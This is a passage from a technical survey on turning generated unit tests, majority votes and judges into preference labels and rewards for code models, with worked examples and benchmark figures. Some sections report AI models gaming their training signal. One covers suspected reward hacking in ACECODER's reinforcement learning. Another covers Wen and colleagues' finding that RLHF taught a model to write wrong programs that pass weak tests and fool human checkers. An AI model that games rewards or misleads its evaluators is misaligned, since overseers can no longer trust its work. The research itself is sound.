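Here $c_i^{(t)}$ is the score of answer $i$ after round $t$, and $u_j^{(t)}$ is the score of test $j$. $L_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $d$ sets how fast the scores change. The researchers used $d = 0.85$ and ten rounds, with 15 answers and 15 tests per prompt.

On the full matrix for the second-largest task, this breaks the tie between A and B and correctly ranks A above B. After one round both answers have 3.55 points, because each passes four tests. But T3, which A and C pass, has 1.85 points, while T5, which only B passes, has 1.00. In the second round A therefore reaches about 8.3 points and B about 7.5. After ten rounds B's score is about 90% of A's, and C's is about 79%.

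The method can't help when T3 is missing. B then passes every test that A passes, and T5 as well, so it always scores higher, however little weight T5 has. Adding more correct answers would not change this, because in CodeDPO agreement with other answers raises an answer's score only through the tests it passes. CodeT's group scores could still rank A above B.

To build the dataset, Zhang, Li and colleagues dropped pairs with identical or very close scores, which left 93,000 pairs for correctness. They added 21,000 pairs for speed. For these, they treated the tests that the best-ranked answer passes as credible and timed the answers on them. The timings provide labels for some pairs of correct answers, which a pass rate can't separate.

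They also compared three ways of ranking answers to HumanEval problems, using the official tests to measure true accuracy. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.86 for the mutual scores, 0.77 for the number of tests passed, and 0.61 for a rule like PLUM's that requires a pass on every test. The all-or-nothing rule is at a disadvantage on this measure because it has only two ranks, but the three methods came in the same order when used to train a model. A model with 1.3 billion parameters started at 31.5% on HumanEval and reached 42.1% with pairs from the mutual scores, 37.2% with pairs from the number of tests passed, and 34.8% with pairs from the all-or-nothing rule. Training on random pairs lowered its score to 21.3%.

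This comparison is somewhat unfair to PLUM, which used filtered tests from GPT-4. The CodeDPO paper also compares its results with PLUM's published ones. On HumanEval, CodeDPO scored higher for one model (83.5% against 80.5%) and lower for another (67.1% against 71.3%). Mutual scoring seems most valuable when the tests are poor, and a good filter may provide much of the same benefit.

### Majority votes and hard tests

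In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a model write only the test inputs. To get the expected outputs, they ran several programs on each input and took the most common result. The programs came either from a stronger model, GPT-4o, or from the model being trained.

On the second-largest task, a vote among A, B and C corrects T5. For the list `[2, 2]`, A and C return `None` and B returns 2, so the expected output becomes `None`. B and C are both wrong, but they fail on different inputs, so the vote also gets the other four outputs right. A is then the only program that passes all five tests. As with CodeT, this method fails if a majority of the programs share the same bug.

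The votes were less reliable on real problems. Jiao and colleagues checked them against correct programs for APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites. GPT-4o's programs produced a correct expected output for 82% of the tests, compared with 63% for programs from the 7-billion-parameter model in training. With about ten tests per problem and 37% of them wrong, a correct program would pass every test only about 1% of the time if the errors were spread evenly. The errors probably cluster on hard problems, but requiring a perfect score is clearly too strict.

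When they trained with ordinary DPO, the researchers therefore required the chosen answer to pass at least half of the tests and to lead the rejected answer by more than 60 percentage points. Any answer that meets the second condition also meets the first, since it must pass more than 60% of the tests to lead by that much. The second condition also excludes the repaired second-largest example, where A leads B by only 40 points. With official tests, they had required a perfect score and accepted any lead.

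Training on the voted tests worked slightly better than training on the official ones. The model solved 17.4% of APPS problems after one round with its own voted tests, compared with 16.9% with the official tests and 15.4% before preference training. Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to the number of tests, because APPS has about five official tests per problem and they generated about ten. When they cut the number of voted tests to no more than the official number, the result fell to 14.8%. The half-point difference is too small to show that generated tests are better than official ones, but the fall to 14.8% is stronger evidence that a short suite of unreliable tests was worse than no preference training at all.

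Liu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *DSTC*, also used only the model's own programs and tests, but they selected one pair of programs and one pair of tests for each prompt. They chose the program that passed the most tests, along with the hardest test it passed, meaning the test that the fewest programs passed. For the rejected program and test, they took the easiest test that at least one program failed, then the worst program among those that failed it.

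They then trained on each program and its test together, joined by a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the test. This is meant to make the label true even if the test is wrong. The order of the two combined texts is right in the narrow sense that the chosen program passes its test and the rejected program fails its own.

However, a wrong test can easily look like a hard one, because correct programs fail it. In the second-largest task without T3, the method selects B as the chosen program, with T5 as the hardest test it passes, and C with T4 as the rejected side. The training text would then pair the buggy program with the mistaken assertion. The label matches the execution results but teaches the wrong behaviour for the prompt.

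Liu and colleagues' method improved the pairs across a whole dataset, as checked with tests from a much larger model. The share of chosen programs that were correct rose from 45.1% to 51.9%, and the share of rejected programs that were correct fell from 23.1% to 16.7%. The share of pairs with a correct chosen program and an incorrect rejected one rose from 26.2% to 36.9%. These figures imply that reversed pairs, in which only the rejected program was correct, fell from about 4% to about 2%. In the remaining 61%, both programs were correct or both were wrong, so most labels still carried no information about correctness.

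DPO with the new selection and joining raised StarCoder2-15B-Instruct's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 74.4%, while DPO alone lowered it to 70.1%. On MBPP, DPO alone did slightly better, at 76.9% against 76.4%. The new method helped more with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need pairs because it trains on single answers marked good or bad. KTO with the new method raised the HumanEval score to 73.8%, while KTO alone lowered it to 62.8%.

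### What PLUM's labels achieved

PLUM also used KTO for its headline results, partly because an all-or-nothing rule often leaves very different numbers of passing and failing answers. The largest gains reported in its abstract are both for Magicoder-DS, which rose 4.8 points on average on the standard benchmarks (from 66.1% to 70.9%) and 11.8 points on LiveCodeBench (from 14.0% to 25.8%).

Other models gained less. CodeQwen1.5-Chat, the strongest model Zhang and colleagues tested, rose from 76.8% to 79.3% on the standard benchmarks and from 23.2% to 25.8% on LiveCodeBench. One version of OpenCodeInterpreter gained only 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench. These gains are modest, but the researchers used only 1,000 to 1,500 prompts per dataset and labelled no answers by hand.

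### A reward model trained on test results

*ACECODER* worked on a much larger scale and used its labels to train a separate reward model. The final dataset contained 87,149 questions and 1.38 million filtered tests. For each question, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was also the base for the smaller of their two reward models. The pair rule yielded 307,509 pairs from only 46,618 questions, so nearly half of the questions that survived the test filter produced no label.

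The researchers tested the reward models by best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one without running any tests. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call many software libraries. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of the 64 answers was correct, so this is the highest score any selector could achieve.

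| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best of 64, 7B reward model | Best of 64, 32B reward model | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

The gains were large for the weaker models and small for the strongest. With the 7B reward model, selection closed about 39% of the gap to a perfect selector for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 11% for Qwen. On HumanEval itself, Qwen's score fell by 0.6 points. Correct programs seem harder to pick out when the wrong ones are more plausible, which is also when a reader would most want help.

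The 7B reward model trained on these labels nevertheless chose better code answers than reward models trained on general preference data. When choosing among 16 answers from Llama, it reached an average of 47.7%. Three reward models that ranked highly on a general benchmark reached between 37.3% and 42.5%, and one of them scored below the 40.9% that Llama reached with a single answer.

To measure how much filtering the tests helped, Zeng and colleagues trained another reward model on labels from the unfiltered suites. Filtering raised the best-of-16 average from 45.2% to 47.7% for Llama and from 56.6% to 57.6% for Qwen, although Qwen's score on the stricter version of HumanEval fell by three points. The unfiltered labels did surprisingly well, accounting for 4.3 of the 6.8 points that Llama gained over a single answer and 1.4 of Qwen's 2.4. This is probably because of the pair rule, since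 with about 18 tests per question and a required lead of 40 points, a few wrong expected outputs seldom decide a label.

### Learning from the labels or from the tests

Zeng and colleagues also compared two rewards for reinforcement learning: the 7B reward model's score, and a reward taken directly from the tests, which was 1 if an answer passed every test and 0 otherwise. Both runs used the same algorithm and the quarter of their questions that had low average pass rates and varied results. The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

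| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

For the two models that had already learned to follow instructions, test rewards and the reward model differ by 0.6 points in opposite directions, which is too little to favour either. For the base model, test rewards are clearly better. They raised its score on the stricter version of HumanEval from 53% to 78% after only 80 training steps. Training with the reward model also improved its results on the short exercises, but made them worse on LiveCodeBench, from 28.7% to 25.7%, and on most of BigCodeBench. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, which is plausible because a base model changes a lot during training and its answers can become very different from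 those the reward model was trained on.

A reward model trained on labels from tests can't learn more about correctness than those tests measure, and it adds errors of its own, but it can score answers to prompts that have no tests. For R1's programming problems, DeepSeek used test results directly as the reward. It had checked the tests against contestants' correct submissions, which made an all-or-nothing reward much safer than it would be with tests written from the prompt alone.

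## Giving test results to a judge

A developer can have a judge pick the better answer after seeing the test results, instead of letting the tests decide the preference label. The judge can disregard a test based on a misreading of the prompt, and can choose between two programs that both work. But the judge may also disregard a correct test, or prefer a broken program because it looks more polished. Whether the labels improve depends mainly on how often the judge would be wrong without the results, and how often the results are wrong.

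### An agent that runs code before judging

Findeis and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Cambridge, built a judge that works in three steps. First, a language model assesses whether running code might help to evaluate each answer. If so, the system passes each answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, a service in which a model writes and runs code. The interpreter can write unit tests, run them over several rounds and draw a conclusion. Finally, a model reads the prompt, both answers and the two conclusions, and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful for either answer, the system uses a judge without tools instead. If a tool seems useful for only one answer, it uses the judge without tools half the time.

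The researchers tried this on 310 of the hardest problems in APPS. Each pair contained the solution supplied with the dataset and a program by GPT-4 that failed the problem's tests. Judges without tools picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The agent raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-3.5 judge from 31% to 71%, and that of ArenaHard, a more elaborate judge that has GPT-4o write its own solution before comparing the two, from 38% to 72%.

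Scores below 50% mean that something biased the judges towards the wrong programs. The correct programs all came from the dataset and the wrong ones all came from GPT-4, so any preference for GPT-4's style counted as an error. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, which were OpenAI models, favoured writing like their own. Running the code gave the judges evidence about correctness and also counteracted a bias that the choice of pairs had made unusually harmful, so the experiment mixes the two effects.

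A rough calculation suggests that the gain would still be large without the judge's bias. Suppose running the code settled some pairs correctly and left the ArenaHard judge at 38% on the rest. Running the code would have to settle about 55% of the pairs for the judge to reach 72%, since 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.38 ≈ 0.72. With the same help, an unbiased judge that could only guess would rise from 50% to about 78%, a gain of 28 points instead of 34. An unbiased judge that did better than chance by reading the code would gain less.

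The result was the opposite on easy pairs based on HumanEval. GPT-4-class judges without tools already agreed with the correct label more than 97% of the time, and the agent lowered agreement by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues think noise from running the code may be partly to blame. A judge that gets 3 pairs in 100 wrong can improve by at most 3 points with a tool, while any misleading result can make it change a correct label to a wrong one. The agent's first step doesn't prevent this, because it checks whether running code could help without checking whether the judge needs help.

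The fixed steps also seem to have mattered. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search, its judgements did not noticeably improve on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Newer models are much better at using tools, so this result may not hold for them.

The agent had similarly mixed results outside code. With a web-search tool, it raised a simple GPT-4o judge's agreement from 63% to 81% on long factual answers. But on a set of hard arithmetic problems, the ArenaHard judge without tools beat every version of the agent. On general chat and safety prompts, the agent fell back on the ordinary judge 74% of the time, and agreement dropped by at most about 2 points.

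### Reward models that call tools

A developer can also build the tool into a reward model. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) did this with a system called Themis. Before scoring an answer, Themis writes out whether it should call an outside tool, and then a rationale that draws on what the tool returned. A final layer turns all of this into a single score. Its training loss adds a second term to the usual ranking loss:

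$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The second term trains the model to write the reasoning, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If $\alpha$ is zero, Themis becomes an ordinary reward model. The training data included examples that needed no tool, so that the model could learn when to call one.

Findeis and colleagues tried Themis on their own datasets and got agreement of 48.0% to 49.5%, no better than guessing. They say their set-up may have been at fault. One likely cause is that Themis's code tool needs unit tests for each pair, which ordinary preference data doesn't include. A developer could have a model write these tests, so the result is weak evidence against using Themis with generated tests. A more lasting drawback is that Themis needs its own architecture and training, whereas the Apple and Cambridge agent can use a stronger model as soon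 as one is available.

A later, separate project, also called *Themis* (2026), trains reward models to score code in many programming languages on several criteria. Its smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored higher than a 70-billion-parameter general reward model from Nvidia on most of the reported measures. Training a judge specifically on code can evidently make up for a large difference in size.

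### People who can run the code

Human judges also misread code, sometimes even when they can run it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students with Python experience judged whether programs for APPS problems were correct. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct decision. They were wrong about 31.3% of the programs.

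The researchers then trained the model that wrote the programs with a reward that imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After this training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. The students' error rate rose to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after.

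Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so the students had to rely more on their tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

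Ten students is a small sample, and the model had only 7 billion parameters. But Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of official tests, about 34 per problem on average, and its wrong programs misled people far less often, so the weak reward was probably the main cause. A generated suite could help by adding large inputs and edge cases, which the students tested poorly, but the study did not try this.

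For many programs, a person can judge the result by using it, without any tests. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users sent a prompt to two anonymous models, ran both programs and voted for the better one. Before voting, users could click through a web page, play a game or edit the code. The site showed the two answers only once both had finished running, so that a faster model had no advantage. It collected about 14,000 conversations over five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which users had sent at least two messages and run the code.

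They then asked 15 models to predict these votes, first from the code alone and then from the code and its output, such as text logs and screenshots. The models could choose either answer or a tie. The table shows how often some models matched the human vote.

| Judge | Code only | Code and execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
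| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 models improved, but both InternVL3 models got clearly worse. The larger one's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on algorithmic problem solving. It may have understood the text output but misread the screenshots.

Even the best model disagreed with a third of the votes. Some of that disagreement probably reflects taste, since the votes record which answer people preferred, not which was correct. Unlike test results, this evidence contains no expected outputs, which removes one source of error but means the judge has to work out whether the output is right.

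### What passing tests leave out

Unit tests can't usefully check the answers to some prompts. One user of *BigCodeArena* asked for a picture of a watery rose at night. A test could confirm that the program draws something, but only a viewer can judge whether the picture looks like a rose. Requests to explain a program or make it easier to read cause a similar problem, because the program's behaviour should stay the same and every good answer passes the same tests.

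Other requirements are easy to state, but the program's output doesn't show whether they were met. For example, a user may ask for a Fibonacci function that uses a loop. A recursive version returns the right numbers and passes the tests, but it doesn't follow the instruction. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Vibe Checker*, collects 30 instructions of this kind, such as a maximum line length or a required documentation format, and pairs each with a program that checks whether the answer complies. Other automatic checks can therefore catch some of the problems that unit tests miss.

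The researchers added five instructions to each problem in two coding benchmarks. The best of 31 models followed all five 46.75% of the time on one benchmark and 40.95% on the other. The extra instructions also lowered the share of functionally correct programs by roughly 6% on average, although none of them changed what the programs were supposed to do.

To see what people value, Zhong and colleagues compared their scores for the models with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote between two answers. A combination of correctness and instruction following matched the coding ratings better than either score alone. On everyday programming tasks, the advanced models differed mainly in instruction following. The comparison is between whole models, though, so it doesn't show how well the combined score would label an individual pair of answers.

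The maintainers who decide what goes into a software project are best placed to judge changes to it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected these merged patches, METR estimated that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

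The maintainers objected that some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and that others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The last two are functional failures that the tests missed, so the gap between tests and maintainers is not entirely a matter of taste. The study probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also dates from 2025, and METR expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

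Maintainers miss faults too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged contributions from AI agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' contributions. Agents and people may have taken on different kinds of work, so the ratio can't be read as a measure of careless review. But reviewers had accepted every contribution that later needed a fix.

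Security flaws are especially easy to miss because ordinary tests check that a program does what it should, and rarely whether an attacker could make it do something else. A function that inserts a user's text straight into a database query can pass every test of normal use and still let an attacker read the whole database. *Vibe Coding* (2025) recommends static analysis, dynamic testing and an audit of outside libraries as well.

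The coding company Cognition tries to measure these wider qualities in its FrontierCode benchmark, for which maintainers write the tasks and grading criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to create one function for all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The printed text is correct, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. The maintainer considered this serious enough to block the patch.

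The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), puts more weight on unstated requirements. In one kind of task, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and a similar part nearby has the same bug. A thorough programmer would fix both. Tests could check both places, but a model that writes tests from the prompt alone would probably cover only the first. At launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

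### Combining tests with preferences

Lu and colleagues' scoring rule for FrontierCode uses tests as a gate. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. For the others, the score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails a blocker} \\ \sum_k w_k\, c_k(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_k(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Unit tests check correctness, ordinary commands check that the project still builds, and a language model judges readability and design. Blockers can cover matters other than correctness, such as speed or changes to unrelated files. The rule prevents good style from making up for a broken program.

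For preference labels, the equivalent is to let the tests decide when only one answer passes and ask a judge when both pass. With independent errors, the earlier made-up suite (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2) gave 72 right labels and 2 reversed ones per 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong program. Both programs would pass in another 18 pairs, where a judge that was right 60% of the time would add about 11 right labels and 7 wrong ones. The developer would get more labels, but the share of wrong ones would rise from about 3% to 10%.

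Even when both programs are correct, the gate can produce wrong labels. The suite would reject exactly one program in 18% of such pairs, and the other would win however badly written it was. In about half of those cases, or 9% of all such pairs, the label would favor the worse program. A judge could not correct these labels because it would not see the rejected program.

A strict gate therefore needs very good tests. OpenAI warns that tests from real software projects can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change, and they may reject other valid solutions. Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a different valid solution and check that the criteria accepted it. They also had a language model adapt some tests to accept harmless differences, such as a different function name. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which is impractical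 for a developer who needs labels for thousands of prompts.

A developer could instead add the pass rate to a judge's quality score, without a gate. A single bad test then lowers a correct answer's total but doesn't eliminate the answer. However, a well-presented wrong answer can win. Once T5 is corrected in the second-largest-value task, answer A passes every test and answer C, which mishandles negative numbers, passes 80%. If a judge gives A 0.4 for quality and C 0.9, then with equal weights A totals 0.70 and C totals 0.85. A wins only if the tests have more than about 71% of the weight.

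No fixed weight solves this, because a program's pass rate depends on which tests are in the suite. If only one of 20 tests used negative numbers, C would pass 95% of them, and A would win only if the tests had more than 90% of the weight. A model trained on such a score could also learn to improve its presentation when a bug is hard to fix.

The remaining option is to give the judge the test results as evidence. In the original second-largest task, neither PLUM's rule nor AceCoder's could label A and B because T5 was wrong. A judge who sees the individual tests could ignore T5 after noticing that it contradicts the prompt. T3 shows that B incorrectly returns 4 for `[4, 4, 3]`. Checking these two short examples against the prompt is much easier than tracing two programs, and it leads to the right label.

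A judge can catch a wrong test only if it sees the tests. The final judge in the Apple and Cambridge agent received only a conclusion about each program, so it could not spot a wrong expected output. A judge based on the same model as the test writer may also misread the prompt in the same way, and one that strongly prefers a certain style may find reasons to excuse a real failure. The most useful examples to show are probably those on which the two programs give different outputs, since they bear directly on the choice.

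A developer can also treat tests differently according to how reliable they are. A program that crashes on an example from the prompt can reasonably lose without a judge's opinion. An output that a model predicted for an unusual input is much less certain, so it is safer to give it to a judge as evidence. If two programs pass all the reliable tests, the judge can compare their design, readability and fit to the request. Any part of this procedure can be wrong, so the developer should compare its labels with those of the judge alone on a sample of pairs where the better program is known. The sample should include easy pairs, because the Apple and Cambridge agent did worse on those than judges without tools.

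## Measuring how well generated tests separate correct from wrong code

A developer can measure a test suite's true positive rate and false positive rate by comparing its verdicts with trusted ones, such as those from a contest site. These rates describe how the suite judges single answers. A preference label compares two answers, so the developer also needs to know how often the suite puts a pair in the right order.

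### From error rates to labels

For a pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the label is right if the suite accepts only the correct one and reversed if it accepts only the wrong one. If the suite's errors on the two answers are independent, then

$$P(\text{right}) = \text{TPR}\,(1 - \text{FPR}), \qquad P(\text{reversed}) = (1 - \text{TPR})\,\text{FPR}.$$

In all other cases the answers tie. When the second probability is subtracted from the first, the product of the two rates cancels:

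$$P(\text{right}) - P(\text{reversed}) = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = J.$$

With the earlier made-up suite (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2), a developer who broke ties by coin toss would get $(1 + J)/2$, or 85%, of the labels right. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the index $J$ in 1950 to summarise the accuracy of diagnostic tests.

The difference between the shares of right and reversed labels equals $J$ even when the errors are not independent, because a pair in which both answers pass adds equally to the TPR and the FPR. But a single wrong test in a suite can change the split between right, reversed and tied labels. Suppose 10 suites out of 100 contain a wrong expected output, which every correct program fails, and the other 90 accept every correct program. The TPR is still 0.9. On the 10 bad suites, a wrong program that also fails produces a tie. A wrong program that gives the same wrong output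 as the test expects passes and reverses the label, as answer B did with T5 in the second-largest task.

| Wrong programs on the 10 bad suites | Right | Reversed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass as often as on any other suite (independence) | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| Always fail | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Always pass | 80% | 10% | 10% |

All three rows have the same TPR, FPR and $J$, but the share of labelled pairs with reversed labels is about 3% in the first row, zero in the second and 11% in the third. To find out how many labels are reversed, a developer therefore has to check actual pairs from the same prompts.

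A wrong test also affects every other pair from its prompt, so the reversed labels cluster by prompt. For rule-based checkers of mathematical answers, Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, which relate $J$ to how a model learns, draw each error independently at random, so they leave out this clustering.

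### Scoring a ranking

When a prompt has several answers, researchers can rank them by pass rate and compare the result with the true order. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the best answer comes first, and bottom-1 accuracy is the share on which the worst comes last. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

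where $n$ is the number of answers and $d_i$ is the difference between answer $i$'s true rank and its rank under the tests. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the tests swap the best two of five answers, $\rho$ is still 0.9, but the top-1 score for that prompt is zero. If only the best answer is correct, that swap is also the mistake that does the most damage to a preference label.

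Coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, is a common score in software testing but can't replace these measures. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that a coverage tool may count the code that runs before an assertion fails, so a test with a wrong expected output can still raise coverage.

In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) built a benchmark for generated tests. They had GPT-4o write many solutions to each of the 164 HumanEval problems, using one prompt that asked for correct code and another that asked for "somewhat incorrect" code. They scored the solutions on an extended set of official tests, about 764 per problem. For each problem, they kept one solution that passed every test and four others whose scores were spread as evenly as possible from nearly passing to nearly total failure. They excluded programs that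 failed completely because of syntax errors or similar faults.

Each model then wrote ten tests per problem without seeing the solutions, and the researchers ranked the five solutions by pass rate. Guessing would put the best solution first 20% of the time. The researchers also had reward models, including AceCodeRM-32B, the larger reward model that Zeng and colleagues trained on test results, score the same solutions without running them. The last column comes from a similar benchmark built on MBPP.

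| Model | Top-1 (HumanEval) | Spearman (HumanEval) | Bottom-1 (HumanEval) | Top-1 (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tests | 55.9% | 0.58 | 60.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o, tests | 76.8% | 0.81 | 76.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, tests | 79.1% | 0.83 | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tests | 83.8% | 0.85 | 81.4% | 77.5% |
| o3-mini, tests | 88.2% | 0.85 | 84.0% | 79.9% |
| AceCodeRM-32B, reward model | 77.4% | 0.68 | 53.5% | 74.9% |

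The reward model finds the best answer about as often as tests from an ordinary model of the same size, and more often on MBPP, but it is much worse at ordering the wrong answers. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a program that fails its tests may still have merits that a reward model could detect. Tests from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, beat the reward model on every measure.

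These scores are probably too optimistic for close pairs. The strongest wrong solution in each set typically fails about a quarter of the official tests. Ten correct tests that sampled inputs in the same way would have a 6% chance of all missing such a bug, but a 90% chance of all missing one that affects 1% of inputs. A test writer aims for edge cases instead of sampling at random, so the real gap between these miss rates may be smaller, but a benchmark with widely spaced answers can't measure it.

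The choice of wrong answers affects the FPR in the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 wrong programs for the second-largest task crash on any input and the other 10 forget to remove duplicates. A suite without T3 would have an FPR of only 10%, although it would miss the one plausible bug every time. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, found that large, unsorted collections of wrong programs inflate scores for this reason. They built a matrix showing which tests each wrong program passes and fails, and used its rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, to count the independent patterns of failure. They then selected a small set of programs that fail in different ways. In the example, the 90 crashing programs would count as one pattern.

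Error rates also change with the model that writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A test suite may degrade less because it runs the code, but a developer should still remeasure the rates after changing the model.

### How accuracy grows with the number of tests

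To explain why a set of unreliable tests can produce a reliable ranking, *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each test as a vote on a pair of one correct and one wrong program. The vote is +1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the wrong one passes, and 0 if both get the same result. The sum of these votes is the number of tests the correct program passes minus the number the wrong one passes. A test's average vote is its TPR minus its FPR, which is Youden's index for that test.

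For a task with one right output per input, this average is easy to break down. Let $q$ be the share of tests with a correct expected output, $c$ the chance that such a test catches the wrong program, and $w$ the chance that the wrong program passes a test whose expected output is wrong. Correct programs fail all the wrong tests, so the average vote is

$$\delta = q\,c - (1 - q)\,w.$$

*Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) reports that between 60% and 73% of the generated tests were correct, and that correct programs still passed more tests than wrong ones. The paper attributes this to correct tests outnumbering wrong ones, but a majority of correct tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for the tests to favour the correct program. Suppose a fraction $q = 0.6$ of the tests are correct, the wrong program fails a fraction $c = 0.3$ of those, and it passes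 a fraction $w = 0.1$ of the wrong tests. The average vote for the correct program is then 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14, and it would stay positive even if only 40% of the tests were correct. If the wrong program shares the misreading behind the wrong tests, so that $w = 0.9$, the average falls to −0.18, and the tests favour the wrong program even though most of them are correct.

More tests help only when the average vote is positive. If it is negative, adding tests makes the wrong order more likely. With the values that give an average of 0.14, and assuming that votes are independent and a coin toss settles ties, 5 tests put the pair in the right order 73% of the time, 10 tests 83% and 25 tests 94%.

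Sun and colleagues prove a related result for ranking many answers. With $m$ tests, an average vote $\bar\delta$ above zero and $n^-$ wrong programs, the chance that a wrong program comes first is at most $n^- e^{-m\bar\delta^2/2}$. Because $\bar\delta$ is squared, tests half as informative must be four times as numerous to give the same guarantee. They assume that a program's results on different tests are independent once its correctness is known. Tests that one model writes from one reading of a prompt can easily violate this assumption, and Sun and colleagues leave correlated tests to future work. If each pair of votes had a correlation of 0.2, the average vote would never be more reliable than that of five independent tests, however many tests the model wrote.

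Ficek and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with the number of tests on their HumanEval benchmark. DeepSeek-R1's top-1 accuracy rose from 78.4% with 5 tests to 83.8% with 10 and 91.6% with 25. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained much less, from 77.5% with 5 tests to 81.8% with 25. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs peaked at 83.7% with 15 tests and fell to 77.6% with 25. On MBPP, even R1 stopped improving at about 80%. Correlated mistakes would explain this plateau, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

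The rule for turning test results into labels matters too. If an answer must pass every test, each added test can catch another bug but can also reject a correct program. Cai and colleagues measured this trade-off on three versions of the CodeContests+ suites.

| Average tests per problem | TPR | FPR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85.7% | 14.0% | 0.72 |
| 62 | 85.1% | 11.2% | 0.74 |
| 97 | 83.8% | 10.7% | 0.73 |

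Going from 62 to 97 tests lowered the FPR by half a point and the TPR by more than a point, so the largest suites were slightly worse overall. The TPR would probably fall much faster if the expected outputs were predicted by a model instead of taken from known correct solutions.

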